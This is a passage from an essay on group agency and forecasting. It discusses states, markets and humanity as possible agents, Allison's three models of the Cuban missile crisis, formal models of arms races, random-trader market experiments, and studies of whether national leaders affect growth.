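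Pettit counts states as group agents too, at least in their dealings with one another. They sign treaties, gather intelligence and have officials who can speak for the whole state. But they are less unified than firms, and their parts often fail to share what they know. Tollefsen quotes the 9/11 Commission, which wrote that the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew". Elections also regularly replace a state's goals, and ministries can pursue conflicting goals between elections. It is therefore safer to attribute goals to a state in one area over a few years, such as keeping a rival's navy out of a strait, than to give it a utility function for everything it does.

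A market responds to evidence. The price of wheat rises on news of a drought, often before most buyers have heard of it. But a market has no purpose. Nobody can speak for it, and it has no procedure for deciding what to aim at next. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, notes that markets can bring about general prosperity without any reflection on whether prosperity is a good aim, because prosperity results from traders pursuing their own interests.

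A competitive market can be described as maximising something, but the description doesn't help us predict what the market will do. In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that, under standard assumptions, a competitive market's outcome maximises a weighted sum of the participants' utilities. The weights come from the market itself. Richer people generally get larger weights, and the weights change when wealth changes hands. We therefore have to work out what the market does before we can find the weights.

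Pettit accepts that an ant colony or a beehive behaves much like a single agent although no insect intends this. He thinks that humans can't form an agent in the same way, because we act intentionally and can answer for what we do. Yet a shopper can intend to buy a loaf without knowing or caring how her purchase affects the price of flour. Pettit would say that she isn't a member of a group agent, since she doesn't knowingly contribute to anything the group does. That rules out markets as group agents in his sense, but it doesn't show that humans could never form something like a hive without intending to. A better reason not to call a market an agent is that it lacks stable purposes.

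Humanity as a whole is the largest candidate for a group agent. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggested treating it as one, made up of everyone who has lived or will live, and asking whether it is patient or prudent. Sandberg considers whether humanity could literally be an agent. One objection is that history follows general laws, just as the pressure of a gas follows from its temperature and volume however the molecules collide, so humanity would have no choices to make. He replies that some small events don't average out. A slipping grain of rock can set off an earthquake, and one meeting at Bretton Woods in 1944 created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Another objection is that history is too chaotic for humanity to have any settled character. Sandberg answers that institutions make human behaviour more regular.

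These replies leave room for humanity to be an agent, but they don't show that it is one. At Bretton Woods, a fairly small number of delegates changed the world economy, but humanity as a whole didn't decide to change it. Sandberg himself thinks that humanity has little autonomy at present, because no institution has enough control over what states do. He sees the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as signs that this could change. By Pettit's test, the states that signed the Montreal Protocol resemble an organised group on ozone. For most other dangers, humanity is closer to the people on the beach, because it may manage to respond to one danger but has no procedure that settles how it would respond to the next.

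Sandberg thinks that better global coordination, perhaps with the help of AI, could gradually make humanity more autonomous. Bostrom's singleton could act as a single agent, but Sandberg notes that its definition doesn't ensure that it would deliberate well.

### Agents made of agents

If firms and states can be agents, then some agents consist of other agents. A minister, her ministry and the state each have goals, and all three sets of goals can affect the same decision. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that researchers lack a theory for such cases. Game theory describes how agents on the same level interact, such as two firms competing for a contract. Kulveit wants a comparable theory of relations between levels, one that can describe in the same mathematical terms a company exploiting its staff or a department using the company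 for its own ends.

A natural starting point is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose every member of a group maximises expected utility, the group does too, and it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. If they all agree on the probabilities, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

This gives an agent made of agents, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also assumes that the members' utilities are known, and if a group relies on its members to report their own utilities, they have a reason to lie. If the engineers value a test rig at 6 and the marketing department values a campaign at 4, equal weights favour the rig, but marketing can get its campaign by claiming to value it at 10.

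A further problem arises when members disagree about the facts. Suppose two partners share the profits of a market stall. One is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow and the other is 90% sure that it won't. If they agree that the first gets everything if it rains and the second gets everything if it doesn't, each expects 90% of the profits instead of half. Both want this deal, but an agent that gave the partners fixed weights would have no reason to prefer it. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Critch proved more generally that when the people an agent serves have different beliefs, the best compromise gives more weight over time to those whose predictions come true. A state that followed such a compromise would appear to change its goals in response to events, even though it was carrying out a single agreement.

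Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, takes up these problems in *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025). By "scale-free" he means that the same theory should apply to parts of a mind, people and whole societies. He compares expected utility theory with active inference, a neuroscience theory in which agents act to make their own predictions come true. He thinks each captures something the other misses, and proposes describing an intelligent agent as a coalition of smaller agents, each with its own goals. These smaller agents would make decisions through procedures that give them little reason to misrepresent what they want. On this view, all agents have some inner conflict, so something can have it and still be an agent.

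Neither proposal is a finished theory. Kulveit mostly sets out what a theory of hierarchical agency should be able to do. Ngo suggests how to build a theory of coalitions from expected utility theory or from active inference, but he gives no formal definition that would let us test whether a given firm or state is a coalition. Nobody can yet take the goals of a ministry's staff and its rules of procedure and calculate what goals the ministry will have in ten years.

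## The view that the question decides the level

Someone who wants to know what a ministry will do next month doesn't need such a calculation. She can look up its budget and standing procedures, or find out what the minister wants, depending on what she needs to predict. Pluralists think the same is true of history. In their view, goals explain some things and processes others, so a forecaster should choose a question before a level of description.

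### Three accounts of one blockade

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. The political scientist Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the blockade with three models:

| Model | How it treats a government | What the analyst looks for |
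|---|---|---|
| Rational policy | As one person choosing the best means to an end | A goal that makes the action sensible |
| Organizational process | As many organisations following routines | What each organisation already did or had trained to do |
| Bureaucratic politics | As officials bargaining with one another | Who took part, what they wanted and how much power they had |

Allison compared foreign policy to a chess game that we can follow only on a screen. Most people would assume that one player was moving the black pieces and trying to win. After several games, they might suspect that separate organisations were each moving their own pieces by a fixed routine. Or they might suspect that several players were bargaining over every move, because the moves kept improving a rook's position while weakening a knight's.

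The rational policy model is best at explaining why the United States did something between ignoring the missiles and attacking them. Kennedy's advisers considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. A blockade showed that the United States was serious without killing any Russians. It left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. Any fight would take place in the Caribbean, where the American navy was far stronger. We can follow this reasoning without knowing who the advisers were.

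The rational actor model doesn't explain why the Americans found the missiles when they did. On 4 October a committee decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where several reports pointed to missiles, but the plane didn't bring back photographs until 14 October. In between, the State Department pressed for less risky methods, such as drones, while the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly. In the end, Air Force pilots flew CIA planes, which they first had to learn to fly. It is hard to think of a national goal this delay served. The organizational process model explains the delay easily, because the CIA and the Air Force had been fighting over U-2 missions for years.

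The bureaucratic politics model is most useful for explaining why Kennedy, who at first wanted an air strike, chose a blockade. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued for a blockade. The president's brother Robert compared an air strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and counsel, joined them. Kennedy trusted these three more than he trusted the people who wanted to bomb. Allison thinks that if the crisis had come in April 1961, before Robert Kennedy and Sorensen took part in such decisions, the United States would most probably have attacked from the air.

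The explanations also depend on one another. Kennedy gave up the air strike partly because the Air Force told him that it couldn't be sure of destroying more than 90% of the missiles in a limited attack. Its planners had classed the missiles as mobile and therefore wanted a much larger attack of at least 500 flights. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving a missile took six days, which made a limited strike an option again. Until then, a routine classification had helped those who argued against an air strike.

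### Was it a fair comparison?

Allison called parts of his reconstruction speculative and expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) admire the attempt to compare explanations but criticize all three models.

Bendor and Hammond think the rational policy model was too simple to get a fair test. Allison's rational government makes its decision once, knows the consequences of each option and barely considers how its opponent will respond. Bendor and Hammond suggest that a better version might include each side's response to the other. If the Americans inspect Cuba closely, the Soviets do better to keep their missiles at home. If the Soviets keep them at home, the Americans would rather save the cost of inspecting. But once the Americans stop inspecting closely, the Soviets do better to install missiles, and then the Americans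 want to inspect again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side does best to act unpredictably. A patchy record of inspection could therefore be rational policy. Ten days of argument about pilots would still be hard to explain this way.

Bendor and Hammond also reject the idea that organisations with simple routines must behave simply. Suppose an agency sets its spending each year by a rule that depends only on last year's spending, $x$, as a share of some maximum:

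$$x_{\text{next}} = 3.7\,x(1-x)$$

Starting from 0.4, the agency spends 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913 in the next five years. Anyone who didn't know the rule would think it was picking numbers at random. Chess is another example, since each piece has only a few kinds of move but nobody could play through all the possible games.

They complain that the bureaucratic politics model includes almost everything, down to the personalities of the officials, with no account of how much each thing matters. They also see little sign of bargaining in the crisis. A president appoints his advisers and can dismiss them, and Kennedy and his closest associates preferred the blockade to the other options, so it wasn't a compromise. The advisers may have wanted the same outcome and disagreed about how to get it, which would have given them more reason to persuade one another than to trade favours. This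 is a good objection to calling the process bargaining, but it doesn't refute Allison's claim about April 1961, because persuasion also depends on who takes part.

The historian Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book still doesn't explain the crisis and leaves some of the original conceptual problems unsolved. But the case for pluralism doesn't depend on these particular models being correct, because it rests only on the point that "why not ignore the missiles?", "why did it take until 14 October?" and "why not bomb?" are different questions, and that a good answer to one may be useless for the others.

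### Why less detail can explain more

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in 1990 that the most detailed explanation available isn't always the best one, using the idea of a program explanation. Suppose water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. The impact of one particular molecule produced the crack, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough to crack it. If that one had missed, another would soon have done the same. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the boiling "programs for" the crack, although it isn't a further blow in addition to the molecule's.

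The same is true of a bakery that closes on the day its flour supplier refuses more credit. The supplier's decision closed it, but after a year of losses, the landlord or the bank would have closed it soon anyway. Someone who knew only about the supplier might think a more patient one would have saved the shop. But the losses alone aren't enough to work out which day it would close. Jackson and Pettit think we need both explanations, because we learn from one what actually happened and from the other that many different histories would have ended the same way.

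Christian List and Peter Menzies gave a stricter test in 2009. A cause must make a difference, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause is present and doesn't occur if it is absent. In an example they took from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The cause is that the triangle was red. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "coloured" is too general, because it would have ignored a green one. Philosophers call a cause proportional when it is as specific as the effect requires.

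This test helps us choose between explanations of the missile crisis. The alliance between McNamara, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen is too specific to explain why the United States reacted strongly, since, according to Allison, American interests and military strength made some strong reaction likely anyway. The Soviet threat is too general to explain why the United States chose a blockade over an air strike, because the threat would have been the same if Kennedy had ordered the strike.

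List and Menzies also showed that a cause at a higher level can rule out one at a lower level. If the effect would have survived small changes in the details, the details didn't make the difference. So a pluralist can't accept every explanation that is true of the events. But the test depends on which alternatives we consider, so we have to specify them before we can say which level explains what happened. For example, if the trainer would otherwise have shown the pigeon a blue triangle, then showing it a scarlet one did make a difference.

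### Where goals come from the situation

Rational-choice theory explains actions as the best means to an actor's ends. In 1994 Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued that it works best where the situation leaves actors little choice, even though it looks like the purest form of agent description. Economists, for example, have had more success explaining firms than shoppers. A firm in a competitive market has to pursue profit or close, whatever its owner wants, while a shopper can keep buying overpriced bread from a relative for decades. Similarly, a political party that ignores votes loses power, but a voter who chooses badly faces almost no consequences.

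On this account, an actor's goal comes from its position. An economist may write that a bakery "wants" to maximise profit without knowing anything about the baker, because the evidence for the goal comes from the market. The explanation describes the bakery as an agent, but it depends on competitive pressure, so it may fail for a firm that gains a monopoly.

This can be reconciled with the argument that goals matter most for an actor without rivals, because predicting what such an actor will bring about takes two steps. We have to find out what it wants and then judge whether it will succeed. An actor's goals are easier to infer when it faces competition, because only certain goals are compatible with surviving it. If the actor is powerful, we can be more confident that it will succeed, because it can get around most obstacles. A world government without rivals would probably achieve its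 goals, but we couldn't infer them from its position and would have to study its leaders, its constitution or the way its designers trained it.

### An arms race as a repeated choice

An arms race shows how much the choice of model affects both the forecast and the advice. Suppose two neighbouring states decide each year whether to arm or hold back. The first number in each cell is the value of the result to state A, and the second is its value to state B:

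| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the fish farmers' choice about filters. If the states choose only once, both arm and get 1, when they could both have had 3.

Now suppose that the choice comes round every year, and that each state values next year's result at $\delta$ times this year's. Both states hold back, but if either ever arms, the other will arm for good. A state that keeps holding back gets 3 every year. A state that breaks the agreement gets 5 once and then 1 every year. Holding back is at least as good if

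$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \ge 0.5$$

At $\delta = 0.9$, holding back is worth 30 in total and breaking the agreement is worth 14. At $\delta = 0.4$, the totals are 5 and about 5.7, so the agreement collapses.

To use this model, we have to know how each government ranks the four results and how much it cares about the future. A prime minister who expects to lose office next month may have a very low $\delta$. Even if we know all this, we can't be sure what will happen, because both states arming every year is also an equilibrium, whatever $\delta$ is. The model also can't represent how a government came to have these preferences, or what would happen if a different kind of state replaced it.

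The obvious intervention is to make cheating easier to detect. If a state could arm for two years before the other noticed, it would get 5 twice, and the agreement would hold only if $\delta$ were at least 0.71. Annual inspections would lower the requirement back to 0.5 without changing what either government wanted.

### An arms race as a feedback loop

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who had driven ambulances in the First World War, described arms races without any such calculation. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two states' military spending. In the simplest version of his model, spending changes at the rates

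$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = kx - ay + g$$

Here $k$ is how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, $a$ is how much the cost of its own weapons holds it back, and $g$ is a standing grievance that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Suppose that $a = 0.3$ and $g = 1$, and that both states start with no weapons. A small change in $k$ then makes a large difference:

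| Year | Each state's spending if $k = 0.2$ | Each state's spending if $k = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

With $k = 0.2$, spending levels off at $g/(a-k) = 10$. With $k = 0.4$, each state's reaction to its neighbour is stronger than the restraint from its own costs, so spending never levels off.

A forecaster can estimate these numbers from old budgets without knowing what anyone in either government believes. But the model can't represent a treaty, because neither state in it looks ahead. Richardson thought his equations described what people would do if they didn't stop to think. Spending also can't grow for ever, so when $k = 0.4$ we can predict that something will have to change, but not whether it will be a war, a bankruptcy or a negotiation.

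In the model, one state can prevent a runaway race on its own by weakening its reaction to the other. If A still reacts at 0.4 but B reacts at only 0.2, spending levels off, though at the high levels of 70 for A and 50 for B. Settling the original quarrel would remove the grievance, but if $k = 0.4$ and the states have already begun to arm, their existing weapons are enough to keep the race going.

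### An arms race as selection

Over several centuries we may care less about what two states spend than about what kinds of state survive. Suppose that militarised states control 1% of the world's resources and peaceful states control the rest. The militarised ones grow 2% a year faster, because they conquer territory or because other states copy them. The ratio of their resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.02 each year, so they will control half of the total after

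$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.02} \approx 232 \text{ years}$$

They will reach 99% after another 232 years. This calculation uses only the starting share and the difference in growth, but it assumes that militarised states stay militarised and that their advantage lasts. Both assumptions are hard to check over such a long period. The model also leaves out the possibility that peaceful states see what is happening and form an alliance, although they would have two centuries to do so.

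Defeating half of the militarised states at the start would cut their share to 0.5%, and they would need about 267 years to reach half, a delay of only 35 years. Halving their growth advantage, perhaps by making conquered territory harder to exploit, would delay the same result by 230 years. Someone who uses this model will therefore worry more about what makes states grow than about which states are dangerous today.

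The models aren't always compatible. If the two neighbours and every other pair of states kept their agreements for three centuries, militarised states would have no advantage and the forecast from selection would be wrong. A forecaster who wants to use both models has to consider whether agreements last long enough to interrupt selection.

### Simulating all of it

One way to avoid choosing a level is to simulate everything together. Schelling's model of segregation, which began with coins on a board rather than a computer, shows what a simulation can add. Suppose pennies and dimes alternate across a chessboard, with each coin standing for a household. Away from the edge, every household has four neighbours of its own kind and four of the other. If each household wants at least a third of its neighbours to be of its own kind, none has a reason to move.

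If you take some coins off at random and put a few back in random places, some households will have too few neighbours of their own kind and will move to empty squares that suit them. Each move changes the mix for both the old neighbours and the new ones, so some of them move too. By the time everyone is satisfied, the board usually has large blocks of pennies and of dimes. In a version included with the simulation program NetLogo, households that want only 30% of their neighbours to be like themselves typically end up with about 70%.

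We couldn't have learned this from the households' wishes or the overall numbers of pennies and dimes, because the result depends on who lives next to whom. A simulated arms race could include the same kind of detail. We could put forty states on a map, let each react to its neighbours by Richardson's rule, allow some to sign treaties, and remove those that lose wars.

The drawback is a large number of unknown quantities. If the simulation has ten and we try five values for each, there are nearly ten million combinations. Running each combination a hundred times, to average out chance, takes almost a billion runs. Some combinations will probably reproduce any past arms race we choose, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence that the simulation is right. Bendor and Hammond had a similar objection to the bureaucratic politics model. Schelling's model avoids the problem because it has few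 variables and a limited purpose. It shows that segregation in a city doesn't prove that the residents are strongly prejudiced, but it doesn't forecast any particular city's future.

### Rules that could prove wrong

"It depends on the question" can be an empty answer. A pluralist could wait to see what happened, pick the level that fits best and say that the question called for it. The only way to avoid this is to commit in advance to rules that could turn out to be wrong.

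One such rule follows from List and Menzies. The analyst describes the outcome as precisely as needed, and includes the actors' goals only if some of the people who might realistically have held their positions would have brought about a different outcome. Applying the rule to the missile crisis suggests leaving goals out when explaining why the United States reacted strongly, but that conclusion could be mistaken. McNamara argued at first that the missiles hardly changed the military balance and that the United States could accept them. If a president with his views would have done nothing, even the strong reaction depended on who was in charge.

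Another rule compares the speed of selection with the length of the forecast. A small growth advantage matters little over ten years but a great deal over five hundred, so a forecaster should study actors' goals to predict the next decade and selection to predict the next five centuries. The rule would fail if growth advantages usually disappeared within a few decades because rivals copied them or united against whoever had them. Historians could check how long such advantages have lasted.

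Allison expected routines to explain how governments carry out decisions, and bureaucratic politics to explain how divided officials choose among many options. The blockade of Cuba tests the first part of this rule. Kennedy ordered the navy to move its line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think, and his aides later wrote that the navy did so. Allison concluded from where the navy had boarded a freighter, the *Marcula*, that the line had stayed where the navy originally planned it. If the aides were right, the president's order overrode the navy's routine, contrary to Allison's rule.

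In 1968 Allison also applied his models to the future, asking why North Vietnam would surrender. On the rational policy model, it would do so when the costs of fighting exceeded the benefits, so bombing should help. He objected that in all five surrenders he had studied, the country gave up only later, when power passed to people who had already turned against the war. He therefore expected North Vietnam to surrender after a change of leaders, or at least a shift of power among them. But North Vietnam never surrendered. American troops left in 1973, and the North won the war two years later. Allison had applied all three models to a question that assumed North Vietnam would lose, and choosing the right level couldn't have corrected that assumption.

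Questions about the long-term future have a similar problem. Suppose we ask whose values will control most of the world's resources in a thousand years. If one actor soon becomes powerful enough to end the competition, the answer depends on that actor's goals; otherwise, it depends on which values help their holders grow. The question is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which level to use. A forecaster would have to estimate the probability that some actor will escape competition, work out both futures, and weight them accordingly.

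## Does it matter who fills the roles?

If other people in the same roles would have produced the same outcome, a forecaster can ignore the goals of the people who actually held those roles. Economists have tested this in laboratory markets by replacing every trader with a program that bids at random. They can't run that experiment on governments, so they have compared countries before and after a national leader died in office.

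### Shoppers who choose at random

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker argued that people buy less of something when its price rises even if they choose at random, because they have limited budgets. Suppose many shoppers each have $12 a week for coffee and buns, and each spends a random share of it on coffee, with every share equally likely. On average they spend $6 on coffee. When coffee costs $2, they buy an average of three cups, and when it costs $3, they buy two. One shopper may buy more coffee after the price rises because she happened to pick a larger share that week, but across many shoppers these random differences average out.

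Peck (2006) gives a general formula. If shoppers with income $I$ spend a random share $\alpha$ of it on a good with price $p$, their average demand is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\bar{\alpha} I}{p}$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average share. The same formula describes a single consumer who maximises a standard utility function and always spends the fraction $\bar{\alpha}$ on the good. Anyone who saw only the totals might therefore attribute consistent preferences to the crowd, although nobody in it has any. Anna and Ben, the two coffee and bun buyers whose preferences were perfectly consistent, had the opposite problem, since no rational consumer would have bought their combined purchases.

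Becker treated firms differently. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains that when a product's price rises, more ways of making it become profitable, so more firms can stay in business, while a lower price drives some out. As in Alchian's argument, supply responds to the price whatever the owners are trying to do.

Becker meant this as a defence of ordinary economics. If markets behave as though people were rational, economists can go on assuming that they are. Shalizi concludes instead that economists should avoid relying on an assumption their results don't need. He attributes the results to institutions, which make people live within their budgets and close firms that keep losing money, and he expects different institutions to produce different economic laws. Ivan Moscati and Paola Tubaro also call the defence weak in *Becker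 random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*.

However, Becker's argument describes how a crowd responds to a price but not how a market arrives at one. In *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Langlois (2009) recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, because his shoppers still take prices as given.

### Traders who bid at random

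Shyam Sunder came across an answer to that question by accident. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), he recalls that many people blamed computer trading for the 1987 stock market crash, and that he started a course on it at Carnegie Mellon University to see whether they were right. His students traded with one another by keyboard, then wrote programs to trade for them. They wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so he and Dan Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code.

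The market was a double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can name asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer's only information was what a unit was worth to it, and each seller's was its own cost. Gode and Sunder's sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and the buyers bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value. These zero-intelligence traders, as Gode and Sunder called them, had no memory and did not learn. For comparison, Gode and Sunder also tested random traders that could bid or ask any price up to $200, even at a loss.

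They measured each market's efficiency, which is the traders' total profit divided by the largest total they could have made. Suppose one buyer values a loaf at $10 and another at $6, while one seller's cost is $4 and another's is $8. The largest possible total is $6, which they make when the $10 buyer buys from the $4 seller and the other two don't trade. If the $10 buyer instead buys from the $8 seller and the $6 buyer from the $4 seller, each trade makes $2, so the total is $4 and the efficiency is 67%.

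Duffy (2004), in *Agent—Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, reports the average results that Gode and Sunder published in 1993. The simulated markets had six buyers and six sellers:

| Who traded | Time per trading period | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs that could trade at a loss | 30 seconds | 78.3% |
| Random programs that could not trade at a loss | 30 seconds | 98.7% |
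| People | 4 minutes | 97.6% |

Gode and Sunder spent months looking for errors in their software and found plenty, but correcting them didn't change the result. The auction favours the right traders even when everyone bids at random. In the example with the loaf, one buyer bids at random between 0 and 10 and the other between 0 and 6, so the buyer who values the loaf more makes the higher bid 70% of the time. Gode and Sunder also used a simple mathematical model with one buyer and one seller who ought to trade with each other, surrounded by others who ought not to trade at all. Expected efficiency never fell below about 80%, however many others there were. An official who assigned goods to people could do far worse.

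In experiments with people, price ceilings lowered prices even when they were set above the price that standard theory predicted, where they should have had no effect. Gode and Sunder found the same result with random traders. Suppose theory predicts a price of $80 and a government bans prices above $120. A random seller with a cost of $40 then asks for $80 on average, compared with $120 without the ceiling. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that random traders reproduced five of the seven effects of price controls that researchers had observed in people and attributed to strategy. Experience did make a difference, because the controls had no effect on prices if the experimenters introduced them after human traders had settled on a price.

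### What the traders contribute

Total profit is only one outcome of a market. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat looked at prices and concluded that random traders never settle on one. They give the example of a day when wheat contracts sell for $624, then $371, later $736, and finally $514. The last price is close to what theory predicts, but they doubt we would say that the price had settled. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people who had already traded for several periods. It was 1.74 for programs that estimated from past trades which offers would succeed, and then chose the most profitable one on average.

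Gjerstad and Shachat also reject Gode and Sunder's claim that the ban on losses is a market rule. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but not from bidding $12 for something worth $10 to her, because only she knows what it is worth to her. The traders themselves refuse such trades, which requires the minimal goal of not ending up worse off.

This criticism is convincing. Giving the random traders that minimal goal raised efficiency from 78.3% to 98.7%, while replacing them with people who could plan and learn added nothing. A process description of this market can therefore leave out almost everything about the traders except that they avoid losses. In a real market, bankruptcy might eventually remove traders who didn't avoid losses, and selection would then have the same effect as the goal, but the simulation had no bankruptcies.

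Whether random traders reach the predicted price also depends on the shape of supply and demand. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price can be far from the prediction when supply and demand aren't symmetrical. Suppose there are more than enough sellers, each with a cost of $50. Theory predicts a price of $50, because any seller who asks for more will lose the sale to another. Random sellers never ask for less than $50 and usually ask for more, so the average price is too high. According to Duffy, Cliff and Bruten tested four shapes, and random traders reached the predicted price only with the one Gode and Sunder had used. Cliff and Bruten's own programs, which adjusted their profit margins in response to recent bids and trades, came much closer to human traders' results with only a little learning.

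Human traders outperform random traders by more in harder markets. Duffy discusses an experiment by Brewer and colleagues in which new units replaced the ones that traders had just bought and sold. Random traders had come close to the predicted price in the original market partly because the most valuable units usually sold early, which narrowed the range of later bids. Constant replacement kept the range wide, and random traders' prices wandered, but human traders still settled on a price. In another experiment, by Van Boening and Wilcox, sellers paid a large cost to enter the market, so they had to guess how many others would enter. People were less efficient than usual, but random traders did much worse.

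Small changes to the rules can also matter. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports replicating Gode and Sunder's results, but finds that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. This makes it harder to apply the 98.7% figure to markets in general, but it supports the broader claim that rules can affect efficiency more than traders' intelligence does.

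Efficiency also doesn't depend on who gets the profit. Ladley reports that over several days of trading, people's individual profits tended weakly to move closer to what theory predicted, while those of random traders didn't. In a related auction, traders who made offers tended to earn less than theory predicted, and those who accepted them earned more. Experienced people learned to avoid this, but random traders didn't. A forecaster might therefore be able to ignore the traders when predicting how much a market will produce, but not when predicting which of them will be rich in ten years.

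### Leaders who die in office

A country's growth often changes when it gets a new leader, but that doesn't prove the leader caused the change. Voters and generals tend to remove leaders when the economy is doing badly, and it might have recovered anyway. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. A heart attack or plane crash would probably coincide with a turning point in the economy only by chance.

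Jones and Olken found 57 such deaths since the Second World War in countries with suitable data, and compared average growth in the five years before and after each one. They tested whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction, when a leader died. A simple average of the changes could be zero even if every leader had mattered, because improvements after some deaths could cancel out declines after others.

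A calculation with round numbers shows why they had to study so many deaths. Suppose chance makes a country's growth vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between two five-year averages will then have a standard deviation of 3.2 points even if leaders make no difference. Now suppose the amount leaders add to growth varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and successors resemble their predecessors no more than any two leaders do. The standard deviation of the difference rises only to 3.8 points. Researchers couldn't detect an increase that small from one death, but they might from several dozen.

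Jones and Olken did find unusually large changes. They estimated that a leader who was one standard deviation better than another would raise annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which after twenty years would make a country about a third richer than it would otherwise have been. They found the effect in autocracies but couldn't detect one in democracies. China, for example, grew faster after Mao Zedong died in 1976.

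The result for democracies doesn't show that anyone could run one equally well. Democratic leaders could matter a great deal, but this test would barely detect their effect if elections and parties keep choosing similar people. When a leader dies, the next in line takes over, and in a democracy that is often a colleague from the same party who won office from the same voters. If the correlation between the quality of leaders and their successors is 0.8 in the calculation above, the standard deviation of the change in growth is 3.3 points instead of 3.8, which is hard to tell apart from the 3.2 that chance alone would produce.

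### Assassins who miss

In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded beside where he had been speaking. Whether an assassin succeeds often depends on this kind of luck, which Jones and Olken used in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). They collected 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which succeeded. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from other countries in many ways, so Jones and Olken compared successful attempts with failed ones.

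"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" (Jones and Olken, 2009) found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after one tried and failed. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. Some of the 13-point difference could come from autocrats who survived and became more repressive, but the outcome would still have depended on whether one person lived.

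This finding matters more for the long-term future than the one about growth. A new leader's effect on growth may end when he leaves office, but a leader who introduces elections changes how much his successors can do. An individual can therefore affect the process that later constrains others. The random traders could not change the rules of their auction, which Gode and Sunder had written.

### Who gets the credit

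Even if leaders affect growth in general, it is hard to tell which of them did. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), William Easterly and Steven Pennings adapted methods that education researchers use to estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test scores. They found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to the leader's contribution, and they could identify a clear effect for only a small number of leaders.

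The earlier calculation shows how this is compatible with Jones and Olken's result. Suppose a country grows 3 percentage points faster than expected under a leader who serves for five years. Chance gives a five-year average a variance of $5^2/5 = 5$, while differences between leaders have a variance of $1.5^2 = 2.25$. The best estimate of the leader's contribution is therefore

$$\frac{2.25}{2.25 + 5} \times 3 \approx 0.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

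and the other 2.1 points are probably luck. There is still a 23% chance that the leader held growth back. After twenty years of equally fast growth, the estimate would be 1.9 points. Few leaders last that long, and most of those who do are autocrats, which may help explain why people give autocrats so much credit for economic miracles.

Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or Luck?*, studied the same problem for leaders in politics, business and sport. They measured how much of the variation in an outcome, such as growth, is associated with changes of leader. They then shuffled the order of each country's or organisation's leaders, so that the terms no longer matched the real dates, and measured again. If leaders matter, the real order should account for more of the variation than the shuffled ones.

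Suppose a country grows by 1% in each of two years under one leader and by 5% in each of four years under the next. The leaders' terms account for all the variation in growth. If we keep the growth figures in order but swap the terms, so that the four-year term comes first, the terms account for only a quarter of the variation. One country isn't enough to show that leaders matter, because growth might have changed that year for other reasons. But if the real terms consistently account for more of the variation than the swapped ones across many countries, that is evidence that leaders matter.

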